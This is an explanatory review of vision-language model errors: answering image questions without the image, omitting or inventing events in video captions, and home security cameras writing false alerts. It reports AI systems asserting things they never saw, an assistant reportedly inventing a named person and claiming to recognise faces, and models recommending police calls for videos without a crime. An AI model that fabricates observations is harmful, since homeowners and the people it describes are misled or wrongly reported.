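| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% / 81.0% | 32.1% / 68.8% | 37.9% / 77.8% |

The mirage score does not correct for guessing. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so a model that scored 75% with the images could keep two-thirds of its accuracy without them just by guessing.

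Ahmed and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4,751 questions without the images. At least one of the five gave the correct answer on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, but five random guessers would have reached 69.9%. For open-ended questions other than yes-or-no ones, where guessing rarely works, at least one model was correct on 17.5%.

Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. They infer that the model has two modes, answering cautiously when told the image is missing and otherwise exploiting subtle patterns in the questions. But in the added sentence they also asked for a written reason, and the sentence contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still instructed the model to answer from the image. Either change could have lowered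 accuracy.

GPT-5.1 scored 28 points higher on MMMU-Pro with the images than without them, so the images clearly affected many of its answers. The researchers don't claim that models ignore the images they receive, and none of these results show that they do. When a model answers a question correctly both with and without the image, accuracy can't show whether the answer came from the image or the text.

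A model's explanation also doesn't show whether the model received the image. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. It outscored the leading vision models and the average radiologist on a held-out test, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. For each question, they generated one response with the image and one without. If both gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image "mirage-like". If the response without the image stated that the image was missing, they labelled the response with the image "non-mirage-like".

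They also had GPT-4o mini rephrase each question four times. Some rephrasings flipped the label, which produced pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to distinguish the two labels.

Chance performance was 50%. Probes that read activations from the run with the image were right 65% to 75% of the time in Ovis2.5-2B, a small open-weight model, and 57% to 72% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, depending on the benchmark. A classifier given only the words of the responses was right 58% to 67% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 45% to 59% for the Qwen3 model. The activations therefore seem to carry some information that the text doesn't.

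Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% accuracy on radiology questions in Ovis. But the labels came from comparing the same two runs, so part of that accuracy may come from how the labels were made.

The probes worked best on radiology questions, whose wording contains few clues. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there, and in the other it answers from the wording of the question. They present this as a hypothesis, because the evidence is correlational and the labels are rough. Two matching answers may both be right because the image showed what the question led the model to expect. The probes also need access to activations, which customers of closed models don't have.

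### Newer models and lower rates

Newer models don't always do better. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported a test on questions about charts with the charts removed. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 88.8%. With looser format rules, the rates were 34.1% and 54%. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the newer model prioritizing the format instruction over declining to answer.

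Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open-weight model. Telling it to answer directly raised its mirage rate on 1,500 blank or mismatched inputs from 44.7% to 89.9%. A monitoring system that requires an event label or an anomaly score for every clip should therefore also accept "no usable image" as an answer.

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 inputs in June. A quarter of the inputs had the correct image. The rest had a black image, a different image from the same field, or an image from another field. The published rates were 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 68.9% for Kimi K3 and 72.6% for GPT-5.4. These are shares of all inputs, including the valid quarter, so the highest possible rate is 75%. As shares of the invalid inputs, they are 76%, 92% and 97%.

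Those figures are probably too high, because the judge checked answers only for uncertainty. An answer that correctly described the wrong picture would have counted as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues had people check 420 responses from their own experiments and estimated a mirage rate of 24.6%, compared with 49.0% from a text-only judge. The text-only judge erred mainly on mismatched images, and its ratings matched people's well on blank ones.

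The rates fell sharply when Miah and colleagues asked the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank in addition to answering the question. Claude Opus 4.8 then accepted 15% of the invalid inputs, Kimi K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. The weakest model still accepted all of them. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

Training can lower the rate further. Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training does little to discourage mirages. If A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, the average training penalty for ignoring the image is

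H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) is what remains when the image is known too. The difference, I(A; V | Q), is the information that the image adds. Suppose the answer to "Is anyone at the door?" is "no" 95% of the time and the image always determines it. A model that doesn't use the image incurs a penalty of only 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't penalise a model for answering when it should decline. The formula explains why training permits mirages, but because it describes an ideal model, it can't predict how often they occur.

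The researchers therefore added blank and mismatched images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response. Across ten open-weight models, the mirage rate on 3,000 invalid inputs ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before this training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after it. The table shows the average of four training runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 1,000 test inputs of each kind.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before | After |
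|---|---|---|
| Mirages on black images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on images from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages on different images from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refusals on correct images | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The improvement came with more refusals on good images, and most of the remaining mirages involved images that resembled the right one. In a separate run, the researchers trained the same model only on correctly matched images, and its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. An operator who fine-tunes a model on its own labelled footage could cause the same problem.

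### Removing or swapping the image as a check

An operator can test for mirages by rerunning the same prompt without the image and with a different image, then comparing the descriptions. Asadi and colleagues propose this kind of comparison, reasoning that if an answer barely changes when the image is removed, the answer cannot depend on the image. They report that in a companion study on heart scans, a system with such comparisons built in had a mirage rate of zero and kept its diagnostic accuracy.

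The prompt has to stay the same, including any line that announces an attachment. The operator should also repeat the original run several times, because descriptions vary by chance. Replacing the original frames with footage of the empty doorway from the same camera is a harder test than replacing them with a picture of a beach. If the model still writes "a woman leaves a box by the door", it can produce that claim without a woman or a box in the footage. If the red jacket disappears from the description, the original frames probably influenced that detail.

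A detail can depend on the image and still be wrong. If the model inferred the white van from the box because the two often appear together, the van disappears from the text along with the box, just as a correct detail would. Someone has to look at the recording again to find that error. The check also misses omissions, since the hand on the door handle is absent from every version of the text.

Testing a model without the frames can also raise false alarms. If couriers come to the door every morning, a model may guess "courier" without the frames and still recognise one correctly when it has them. A refusal on a black image is hard to interpret too, because it shows how the model handles missing input, not what it relied on in the original run.

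Testing the model in advance won't reveal that a later upload failed, so software has to check each input as it arrives. Black frames are easy to catch. Miah and colleagues detected nearly all blank images, using simple pixel statistics as a first filter. They also built a detector that uses a separate model to score how well an image matches the question. It wrongly accepted 10% of the invalid inputs overall, but on one set of chest X-ray questions its score was no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from another. A prompt like "Describe this clip" suits any clip, so it would give such a detector almost nothing to match. To catch an old clip sent again from the same camera, the operator would need to compare timestamps or file identifiers.

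## Videos containing an event that does not fit

A model that receives every frame can still leave an event out of its description. The risk seems greatest when the event has little to do with the rest of the video, such as someone putting a hand on a door handle in an hour of footage of deliveries. Measuring this risk requires scoring omissions as well as hallucinations.

### Scoring hallucination and omission together

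*ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) scored free-form video captions for hallucinated and omitted details. Its 500 videos averaged 26 seconds and had detailed captions that people had written or corrected. Each model normally received 16 frames and a request to describe the video in great detail. GPT-4o then compared the model's caption with the human one, without access to the video. It classified each sentence of the model's caption as a summary, a visual description or an action, and judged whether the human caption supported it, contradicted it or did neither. For supported sentences, it also identified the supporting line.

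An unsupported sentence adds 1 to the caption's cost. A supported sentence adds nothing, except that each pair of actions in the wrong order adds 0.1. An algorithm looks for the matching between the two captions with the lowest total cost, so that one bad match does not make correct sentences seem out of order. The hallucination score, ArgusCost-H, is this total as a percentage of a maximum:

ArgusCost-H = 100 × total cost ÷ [(n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2]

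Here n is the number of sentences and d is the number of supported action sentences. Suppose three of a caption's ten sentences are unsupported, four are supported action sentences in the right order, and three are other supported sentences. The total cost is 3 and the maximum is 6.6, so the score is 45%, although only 30% of the sentences are unsupported. The score can therefore be well above the share of unsupported sentences, even though Rawal and colleagues describe it as a rate of hallucination.

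The omission score, ArgusCost-O, reverses the roles of the two captions. It measures how much of the human caption the model's caption fails to support.

Of the 23 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination score (ArgusCost-H), at 41%, and its omission score (ArgusCost-O) was about 60%. GPT-4o's hallucination score was about 44%, and the small open-weight model InternVL2-4B had the highest, at 80%. Most models did worse on omission than on hallucination. One version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video nearly matched GPT-4o on hallucination, at 45%, but its omission score was 85%. The closed models date from February 2025 or earlier. In *Beneath the Scores*, Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) ran the same test on five open-weight systems and got hallucination scores of 51% to 66% and omission scores of 82% to 84%.

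Both scores probably overstate the errors that matter to a monitor. The judge checks sentences against a human caption, so it can mark a true detail as a hallucination if the caption omits it. When 26 students watched some of the videos, they agreed with 91.3% of the judge's verdicts, and most disagreements were over visual details that the judge rejected and the students accepted. The omission score counts every sentence of a very detailed human caption, including sentences about the background.

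Rawal and colleagues also varied the number of frames from 2 to 64 on 50 of the videos. More frames reduced omission in all five models. Hallucination fell steadily in three, but went up and down in MiniCPM-V-2.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. In both this test and *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026), giving models less visual evidence mainly increased omission. The second study used software that discards 90% of a video's visual tokens. With two standard methods of choosing which tokens to keep, the omission score rose from 73.3% to 79.0% and 80.6%, while the hallucination score went from 55.1% to 51.5% and 56.2%.

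### Inserting a clip from another video

*NOAH* tests what happens when a video contains an event that does not belong. It takes 1,000 videos of human activities, each with at least four annotated events, and inserts a clip from a different video into each one. It uses three clips per video, chosen as the most similar, the median and the least similar by an automatic measure of visual content, and tests each clip at the start, in the middle and at the end. This produces nine versions of every video, or 9,000 composites, averaging 199 seconds in length.

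They expected the narrative prior, the pull towards a coherent story, to cause both omissions and hallucinations. In one of their examples, a model describing a vacuum cleaner advertisement left out a scene with a noise meter. In another, a model invented an event to connect two unrelated scenes in a resort advertisement.

GPT-4o served as the judge, comparing each caption with a list of the video's events. The benchmark has five measures:

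- Caption hallucination rate (CHR): the share of captions with at least one hallucinated event.
- Caption omission rate (COR): the share of captions with at least one omitted event.
- Event hallucination rate (EHR): the share of a caption's events that lack support, averaged over all captions. This is an unsupported-event rate.
- Event omission rate (EOR): the share of the original video's events that the caption leaves out, averaged over all captions.
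- Inserted-event omission rate (IEOR): the same as EOR, but for the events in the inserted clip.

CHR is calculated over captions and EHR over events, much as CHAIR's two forms are calculated over captions and objects. The table shows results for three models, each with 128 frames per video and 9,000 captions. The first figure in each cell comes from GPT-4o as judge and the second from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

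| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHR | 44.2% / 47.8% | 49.4% / 41.4% | 70.5% / 64.2% |
| EHR | 9.7% / 8.8% | 13.6% / 10.7% | 24.7% / 18.3% |
| COR | 56.8% / 38.3% | 86.4% / 75.1% | 93.5% / 86.3% |
| EOR | 15.3% / 9.3% | 26.3% / 19.2% | 39.3% / 32.4% |
| IEOR | 19.1% / 11.1% | 40.1% / 32.5% | 34.4% / 27.7% |

The two judges rank the models in mostly the same order, but the rates depend heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash omitted 19% of inserted events by one judge's count and 11% by the other's, and the judges disagree about whether it or GPT-4o had more captions with a hallucination.

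With GPT-4o as the judge, 11 of the 15 models omitted inserted events more often than original ones. The gap was large for GPT-4o itself, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B omitted the inserted events less often. The comparison is rough because inserted and original events may differ in length and in how easy they are to describe.

### Narrative prior or too little evidence

NOAH isolates the effect of the surrounding video with a controlled test on three open-weight models. Each model described the inserted clip alone, from eight frames, and then the composite, from eight frames of the original video plus one frame of the clip. Each model also answered questions about whether an event was present, and got credit only if it both confirmed the inserted event and rejected an absent one.

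| Model | Clip's events omitted, clip alone | Clip's events omitted, composite | Questions correct, clip alone | Questions correct, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 80.8% | 90.7% | 67.8% | 58.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 68.4% | 83.0% | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 56.0% | 58.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% |

Omissions rose in all three models, and NOAH concludes that models disregard the clip to keep the story coherent. But the models received eight frames of the clip when it was shown alone and only one when it was part of the composite. One frame may not show what is happening, and the caption also has to cover eight other frames. Either effect could increase omissions without any preference for a coherent story. A fairer test would show the same single frame alone or put eight frames of the clip into the composite. It could also compare a clip that continues the story with one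 that interrupts it, using one frame of each.

The table also shows that the models omitted more than half of the clip's events even when the clip was shown on its own. For LLaVA-OneVision, the composite raised the omission rate by only 2.4 percentage points.

The evidence on hallucination is easier to interpret in one respect, because both conditions included the same eight frames of the original video. Adding the foreign frame raised EHR by 1.6 to 4.0 points. However, it also gave the models another event to describe from a single frame, and a wrong guess about that event would count as a hallucination. With the foreign frame added, Video-LLaVA omitted more of the original events, while the other two models omitted fewer.

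LLaVA-OneVision tended to omit clips that closely resembled the rest of the video, possibly because it merged them with the surrounding events. If it were suppressing whatever didn't fit the story, we would expect it to omit the least similar clips most often. For Video-LLaVA, a clip's position mattered more than its similarity, and the model mostly missed clips at the start or in the middle.

NOAH also compares the probabilities that two of the models gave each next word with and without the clip. LLaVA-OneVision's probabilities changed throughout the caption. This change shows that the clip influenced the text, but any new footage could do that, so it does not show that the model prefers coherence.

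The results with more frames are more directly relevant to the question. This table shows how often two models omitted the original and inserted events.

| Frames | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, original | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, inserted | mPLUG-Owl3, original | mPLUG-Owl3, inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.9% | 75.5% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| 16 | 50.3% | 73.0% | 53.9% | 51.9% |
| 32 | 48.0% | 73.5% | 50.6% | 47.0% |
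| 64 | 46.8% | 75.7% | 37.7% | 33.6% |

Extra frames helped mPLUG-Owl3 with both original and inserted events, as they would if the problem were a lack of evidence. They helped LLaVA-NeXT-Video only with the original events, which fits a narrative prior better. The LLaVA-NeXT-Video result is uncertain because the series may mix judges. Its eight-frame figures are identical to those from the Gemini judge, whereas the GPT-4o judge gave 71.1% and 82.5%. Even so, omission of the inserted events did not fall from 16 frames to 64.

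Some eight-frame models may not have received any frames from the inserted clip. The shortest clips last an eighth as long as the original video, so they make up a ninth of the composite. A clip of that length placed in the middle runs from 44.4% to 55.6% of the way through. If a model takes one frame from the centre of each eighth of the video, the nearest frames fall at 43.75% and 56.25%, on either side of the clip.

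With 128 frames, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 97.0% of the question pairs about the inserted event but left 35.1% of inserted events out of its captions. The absent events in those questions were easy to reject because they came from random videos. Even so, the model apparently had enough information to recognise many events that it didn't report.

Gong and colleagues provide indirect evidence from question answering. They gave three open-weight systems 2,522 questions about long videos, in which the relevant moment typically lasted 10 seconds out of 26 minutes. Showing the systems the right moment instead of a random stretch of the same length raised accuracy by about 17 to 18 points. Removing three-quarters of the frames from the right moment lowered accuracy by 5.7 and 1.7 points for two of the systems, and neither drop was clearly different from zero. Removing frames therefore did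 much less harm than showing the wrong part of the video. As with POPE, however, the questions specified what to look for.

When Gong and colleagues replaced those frames with others from at least a minute away, accuracy fell slightly further. They conclude that wrong evidence is substantially more harmful than missing evidence, but the two conditions differed by only 1.0 to 2.7 points, with overlapping margins of error.

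Models can also read individual frames correctly but combine them into the wrong event. *ELV-Halluc* calls this semantic aggregation hallucination and argues that it becomes more common in videos with many events. This error could account for some of the invented links between scenes in NOAH. The composites therefore show that models often omit foreign events, but not how many of those omissions the narrative prior causes.

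### Why average omission rates hide the problem

For a monitor, which events a description omits matters more than why it omits them. People review footage to find events such as a break-in, a fall or the wrong person at the door, which are rare and usually unrelated to what happens around them. An average omission rate is therefore almost useless for estimating how often descriptions omit these events.

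Suppose the shop has 1,000 clips with five ordinary events each, and ten of them also show somebody trying the door handle. If one system's descriptions omit 26.3% of the ordinary events and 40.1% of the attempts, which are GPT-4o's rates in NOAH, its overall omission rate is 26.3%. If a second system omits the same share of ordinary events but all ten attempts, its overall rate is 26.4%. A buyer comparing only the overall rates would not notice that the second system misses every attempt to open the door.

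NOAH's rates do not apply directly to footage from a fixed camera. Its inserted clips are long and change the scene abruptly, while the man at the shop door touches the handle for less than half a second in a setting that never changes. Such a brief event is easier to miss, and the unchanging background most resembles the high-similarity composites, which LLaVA-OneVision handled worst.

An older test, EventHallusion, uses unusual events without splicing videos together. According to *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026), 109 of the test's videos show rare events throughout and 193 mix rare and common ones. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 58.9 out of 100 for how well its descriptions matched the events in this test, and a model of the same size trained with rewards for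 individual claims scored 69.5. A mismatch can be an omission or a misreading, so these scores are not omission rates.

The operator's instructions can make a model more likely to omit such an event. In a psychology experiment, people counting ball passes in a film failed to notice a woman walking through with an umbrella. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) adapts the counting task to VLMs and reports that models given a task omit safety-critical signals they could otherwise mention.

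### Opposite failures in 2026 models

The best data on newer models come from the human corrections in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, which date from August 2026 and cover 196 clips, most about ten seconds long. Each caption had an overview and a timeline of shorter windows. One column of the table shows how often annotators accepted the overview unchanged, on the 172 clips with a verdict for all six models. Each of the other columns covers one kind of error and shows how many of each model's captions (187 to 194 per model) had at least one such error when annotators checked the timeline.

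| Model | Overview accepted | Factual error | Important omission | Events badly divided or timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72.7% | 24.9% | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.1% | 36.4% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 71.5% | 33.5% | 13.9% | 10.8% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 69.8% | 32.1% | 19.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.1% | 46.4% | 19.3% | 6.8% |

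The acceptance rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B are too close to separate statistically, but the two models fail in different ways. Qwen3.8-27B made the most factual errors but was the best at dividing a clip into events. Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer factual errors but had the most omissions and the worst timelines. Its errors are less dangerous if the main concern is a false accusation, but its omissions are a serious weakness for someone searching the text for a rare event.

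One of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors looks like the result of a narrative prior. A clip showed one person wiping a tiled wall, with a cloth in one hand and a bottle in the other. The model attributed the hands to two people and described them squeezing and twisting the cloth together, which did not happen. It also omitted the wiping.

Muse Spark 1.2 came second on accepted overviews, but 16.3% of its captions had at least one window that needed an almost complete rewrite, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3.8-Max. Across all six models, 35.1% of accepted overviews came with a timeline in which the same annotator rejected at least one window.

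These omission rates are minimums. Annotators recorded error types only in text they rejected, and each caption had one annotator and a reviewer who could see the annotator's work. The clips are also short and mostly show one activity, so an event had little chance of clashing with a longer story.

Models that omitted less did not tend to make more factual errors. The correlation between omission and factual-error rates was −0.02 across the six models, and the correlation across all 4,672 windows was −0.01. Among rejected windows alone it was −0.52, but this apparent trade-off comes from the selection. Every rejected window has at least one error, so a window without an omission must have some other error.

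Individual models can still keep either hallucinations or omissions low by allowing more of the other. *EVA-Cap* (2026) reports that a model called HumanOmniV2 had a hallucination rate of 12.3% but missed 49.2% of events.

*OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* (2026) suggests that omission is also the bigger problem in newer models. GPT-5.6 answered about 8,000 multiple-choice questions using only a model's captions, and could choose "not mentioned". With Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions, it chose the correct answer 42.6% of the time, "not mentioned" 53.9% of the time, and a wrong answer 3.5% of the time. With Gemini 3.5 Flash's captions, the figures were 27.1%, 70.9% and 2.0%. These results show that a mostly accurate caption may leave out much of a video, but they are not omission rates for important events, because a caption can reasonably leave out many of the details in such questions.

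Separate scores for sound and picture can reveal further gaps. In *OmniCapBench* (2026), a test with 786 videos, Seed2.0 scored 72.6% (F1) for identifying shots, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 76.2%. For sounds and speech, Seed2.0 scored 4.5% and Gemini 63.3%. An operator who relies on descriptions to report breaking glass or a shout would need the score for sounds and speech.

Even a detailed score can fail on unfamiliar footage. Gong and colleagues used an automatic checker to find answers that lacked support in the video. On its own benchmark, the checker distinguished clearly between systems and flagged 42% to 65% of their correct answers as insufficiently supported. On a second set of long videos, it labeled nearly every answer a hallucination. Supplying the right footage there raised accuracy by about 17 points but barely changed the checker's score. Gong and colleagues recommend that, before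 relying on a checker, people give a system the right footage and then the wrong footage and see whether the score changes.

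## Home security cameras that write their own alerts

Older home security camera apps sent alerts such as "motion detected", and the owner had to open the clip to learn more. Google, Amazon's Ring and the camera maker Wyze now sell subscriptions in which an AI model writes alerts describing what happened. Usually one person reads the alert on a phone, possibly at work, and has to decide within seconds whether to worry.

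### From clip to notification, summary and search

Google launched Gemini for Home in October 2025. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the system writes a short and a long description of each event that a Nest camera or doorbell records. The short one appears in the phone notification, which may first read "Person seen" and later change to "Person rides bike outside". Every evening, the system writes a summary of the day called Home Brief. Owners can search past events by description, using phrases such as "Unfamiliar visitor".

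Some events never get a description. The system can describe nine kinds of sound, including breaking glass and gunshots, but only after motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle has triggered a recording. In November 2025, it stopped describing clips in which it detects only generic motion, according to release notes from Google (2026). This reduces clutter, but if the detector fails to recognise a person in the dark, the clip may get no description for a later search to match.

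Google promotes the descriptions as a replacement for watching footage. *Gemini for Home*, its launch announcement, promises "alerts that tell the whole story". On its store page, Google gives the example of asking when a brother came to the door, "so you don't have to watch the footage to find out". The help page has no warning that descriptions may be wrong, although users must accept a set of disclosures before turning the feature on.

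Ring is more open about errors. Its *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)* warns that descriptions "might occasionally be inaccurate" and lists common causes, such as poor light, fast movement, bad weather and distance from the camera. Ring describes only the first few seconds of an event so that the notification arrives quickly. If the man in the shop example reached the door handle ten seconds after the recording began, the alert would mention only his arrival, however good the model was. When an owner shares a video, the recipient also gets the model's description.

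Ring is also testing a filter that notifies owners only of events that depart from recent patterns. The filter works with the descriptions, so errors in them could affect which notifications owners receive. A false report of a bear would depart from recent patterns, so the filter may let it through. If the model mistakes a burglar for a courier, the filter may withhold the notification. The clip stays in the event history, but the owner has less reason to open it without a notification.

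### Fires, bears and people who weren't there

A 2026 Wall Street Journal article, carried by To Vima, collected cases of home security cameras sending false alerts. Kristi Buckley was at work in Houston when her Wyze camera reported that her neighbour's house was on fire, but the video showed the red brake lights of the neighbour's car. An Amazon Ring camera on Long Island reported a bear that was actually a raccoon. An Amazon Blink camera in Florida reported someone at a glass door after picking up the reflection of the owner's niece, who was inside.

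Google's system has produced similar errors. *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an exorcism* (Android Authority, October 2025) reported on a Home Brief that described someone walking into a living room, sitting on a recliner and returning in the evening. The owner said the house had been empty for the whole 24 hours. Another user's indoor cameras described a passing car's headlights as a person moving in the room, and a similar mistake could explain the visitor in the Home Brief.

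Other errors concern actions. A reviewer at 9to5Google found that Gemini had described him as loading a bicycle into his car, when the object was a disc golf cart and he was not loading it. It also described his wife as placing a package on the porch when she was taking out the rubbish. Packages often appear on porches, so a learned association between the two could explain that mistake, but nobody tested this.

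Reports of errors continued in 2026. Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* describes an Australian user whose cameras kept reporting cats as raccoons, although raccoons do not live wild in Australia and the user had set the location correctly. They also sometimes described kangaroos as people. But the reviewer in SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* found few errors, and several owners said on Reddit that their summaries were accurate.

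The most worrying example for a security camera comes from a test by The Verge, cited by 9to5Google, in which a homeowner walked past the camera with a shotgun and Gemini called it a "garden tool". Gemini also left a knife out of a summary. It was unclear whether the model had misread the objects or Google had designed the system to avoid naming weapons. A rule against naming weapons would explain the missing knife, but it explains "garden tool" less well unless the model replaces words it has learned to avoid with harmless ones. Google lists gunshots among the sounds the system can describe, so it has not excluded all references to firearms. Google does not explain the missing weapons on its help page or in its release notes up to June 2026.

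A tester could film the same walk with a shotgun and then with a rake, and give both sets of frames to a Gemini model outside the Home app. If that model identifies the shotgun, the app's instructions or filters are the likelier reason the app did not, although the app might also use a different model or smaller images. The cause matters to owners because a better model might fix a misreading but would not change a deliberate rule.

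### Why the anecdotes give no error rate

All these cases are anecdotes, several from unverified Reddit posts, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. Google's release notes list improvements in telling cats from dogs, identifying animals' colours in poor light and describing people, but give no error rates from before or after the changes. Ring's "occasionally" and a Wyze executive's statement that descriptions are usually accurate are not measurements either.

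Published stories about wrong descriptions would look much the same whether one description in a thousand was wrong or one in ten. If one million cameras each produced ten descriptions a day, owners would receive 10,000 wrong descriptions a day at the lower rate and a million at the higher rate. Even the lower rate would provide more than enough examples for a newspaper article.

The stories are also skewed towards errors that owners notice and want to share. An owner who knows the house was empty notices an invented visitor at once, and a false report of a bear is funny enough to post online. But if an alert leaves out someone trying the back door, the owner may never find out and so has nothing to report. The collection is therefore even weaker evidence about omissions than about hallucinations.

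### How a wrong alert becomes a record

In a hypothetical case, headlights sweep across an empty living room at 6:10 p.m., and the system writes "A person walks through the living room". Another car passes at 9:40 p.m., and it writes "A person enters the living room". If the evening summary draws on these descriptions, it may read, "Someone came home at about 6:10 and returned to the living room later in the evening." The summary adds a homecoming that neither alert mentioned. It also treats the two errors as the movements of one person, which a model's tendency to connect events into a story might encourage.

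Weeks later, the owner searches for anyone who was in the house that day and finds two matching events. They seem to confirm each other, although headlights caused both. Google attaches video clips to its summaries and search results, so the owner can still watch them and see that nobody was there. If the system had left out a real visitor, the search might return no clips to check.

Opening the clip is a better way to check an alert than asking the assistant about it. In Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025), one user described a summary in which "Michael" took out the rubbish. The user had taken it out himself and had never entered that name. When he asked the assistant about it, it reportedly said that it could identify faces he had not named, and listed dates on which it had seen Michael. Another user, a man living alone, appeared in a summary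 as "Sarah". Nobody verified either account. Google said it was investing in better identification, but did not explain where the names came from.

Since May 2026, Google has also let owners describe a camera event in plain language and have that event start an automation, such as turning on lights. An error can cause an action before anyone has read a description. Google advises owners to choose things the camera can see clearly and to use general words such as "person".

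### Why most intruder alerts could be false

Intruders are very rare, and the rarer an event is, the larger the share of alerts that are false, as with the attempts on the shop's door handle. Suppose a camera records 1,000 clips inside a house. Two show an intruder and the rest show no one. The system reports a person in 1% of the empty clips and 90% of the clips with an intruder.

Real alerts: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

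False alerts: 998 × 0.01 = 9.98

Share of alerts that are real: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9.98) = 15%

The owner would receive about 12 alerts, and about ten of them would be false. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.8 | 10.0 | 15% |
| System detects every intruder | 2.0 | 10.0 | 17% |
| False reports fall to 0.1% of empty clips | 1.8 | 1.0 | 64% |
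| Two intruder clips in 100,000 | 1.8 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

Perfect detection barely raises the share of alerts that are real, while a tenfold cut in false reports makes most of them real. The last row is probably closer to most homes, where years can pass without a break-in.

A second alert adds strong evidence of an intruder if it is independent of the first, but little if both have the same cause. In the original example, a clip with an intruder is 90 times as likely to produce an alert as an empty one (90% against 1%), so each independent alert multiplies the odds of an intruder by 90. The odds start at 2 to 998. One alert raises the probability to 15%, and a second independent alert about the same situation would raise it to 94%. But false alerts are often not independent. Buckley's camera kept reporting the fire, presumably because the same lights kept appearing.

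An owner who receives mostly false alerts has good reason to take the next one less seriously. Vanessa Soderstrom, the owner in Florida, told the Journal that the alert about a person at her glass door frightened her. She was less concerned when the camera later reported a brown bear in the yard, and the bear turned out to be Soderstrom herself in brown clothes. This is one person's account, and a bear may have seemed less plausible than an intruder anyway. But Ring advertises its filter as a way to reduce "notification fatigue", so the company evidently expects owners to tire of alerts. Other readers make the opposite mistake and trust text they should check.

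In the original example, an owner who ignored every alert would be right about six times in seven but would miss the intruder the other time. Opening the clip each time is sensible and takes little effort, but the description was supposed to save the owner that work.

### Asking models whether to call the police

A bad decision can also follow from an accurate description. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, gave three models up to ten frames from each of 928 videos that Ring owners had posted publicly in 2019. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. They repeated each question three times per video, which gave 2,784 responses per question from each model. Human annotators had labelled about 39% of the videos as showing a theft or an actual or attempted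 break-in.

| Model | Said a crime was happening | Recommended police, all videos | Recommended police, videos without a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% | 43.0% |

GPT-4's figures exclude refusals, which left 2,002 answers about crime and only 538 about calling the police. Claude recommended calling the police almost equally often for videos with a crime and videos without one. In neighbourhoods where white residents were not the majority, the rates were 45.4% and 45.1%.

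These results are dated because the models are from 2023 and early 2024, although the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still uses the study as an example. The videos are unusual, because people tend to post clips that worry them. At Gemini's rate, 998 clips without a crime would produce 384 recommendations to call the police, though ordinary footage would probably produce fewer.

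Jain and colleagues call this pattern norm inconsistency, meaning that a model applies different standards in similar situations. The two answers do not always conflict, since a person might reasonably call the police about a prowler who has not committed a crime. The models may also have been less likely to say "crime" because developers had restricted what they could say, as Jain suggested to MIT News, which raises the same doubt as the unnamed shotgun.

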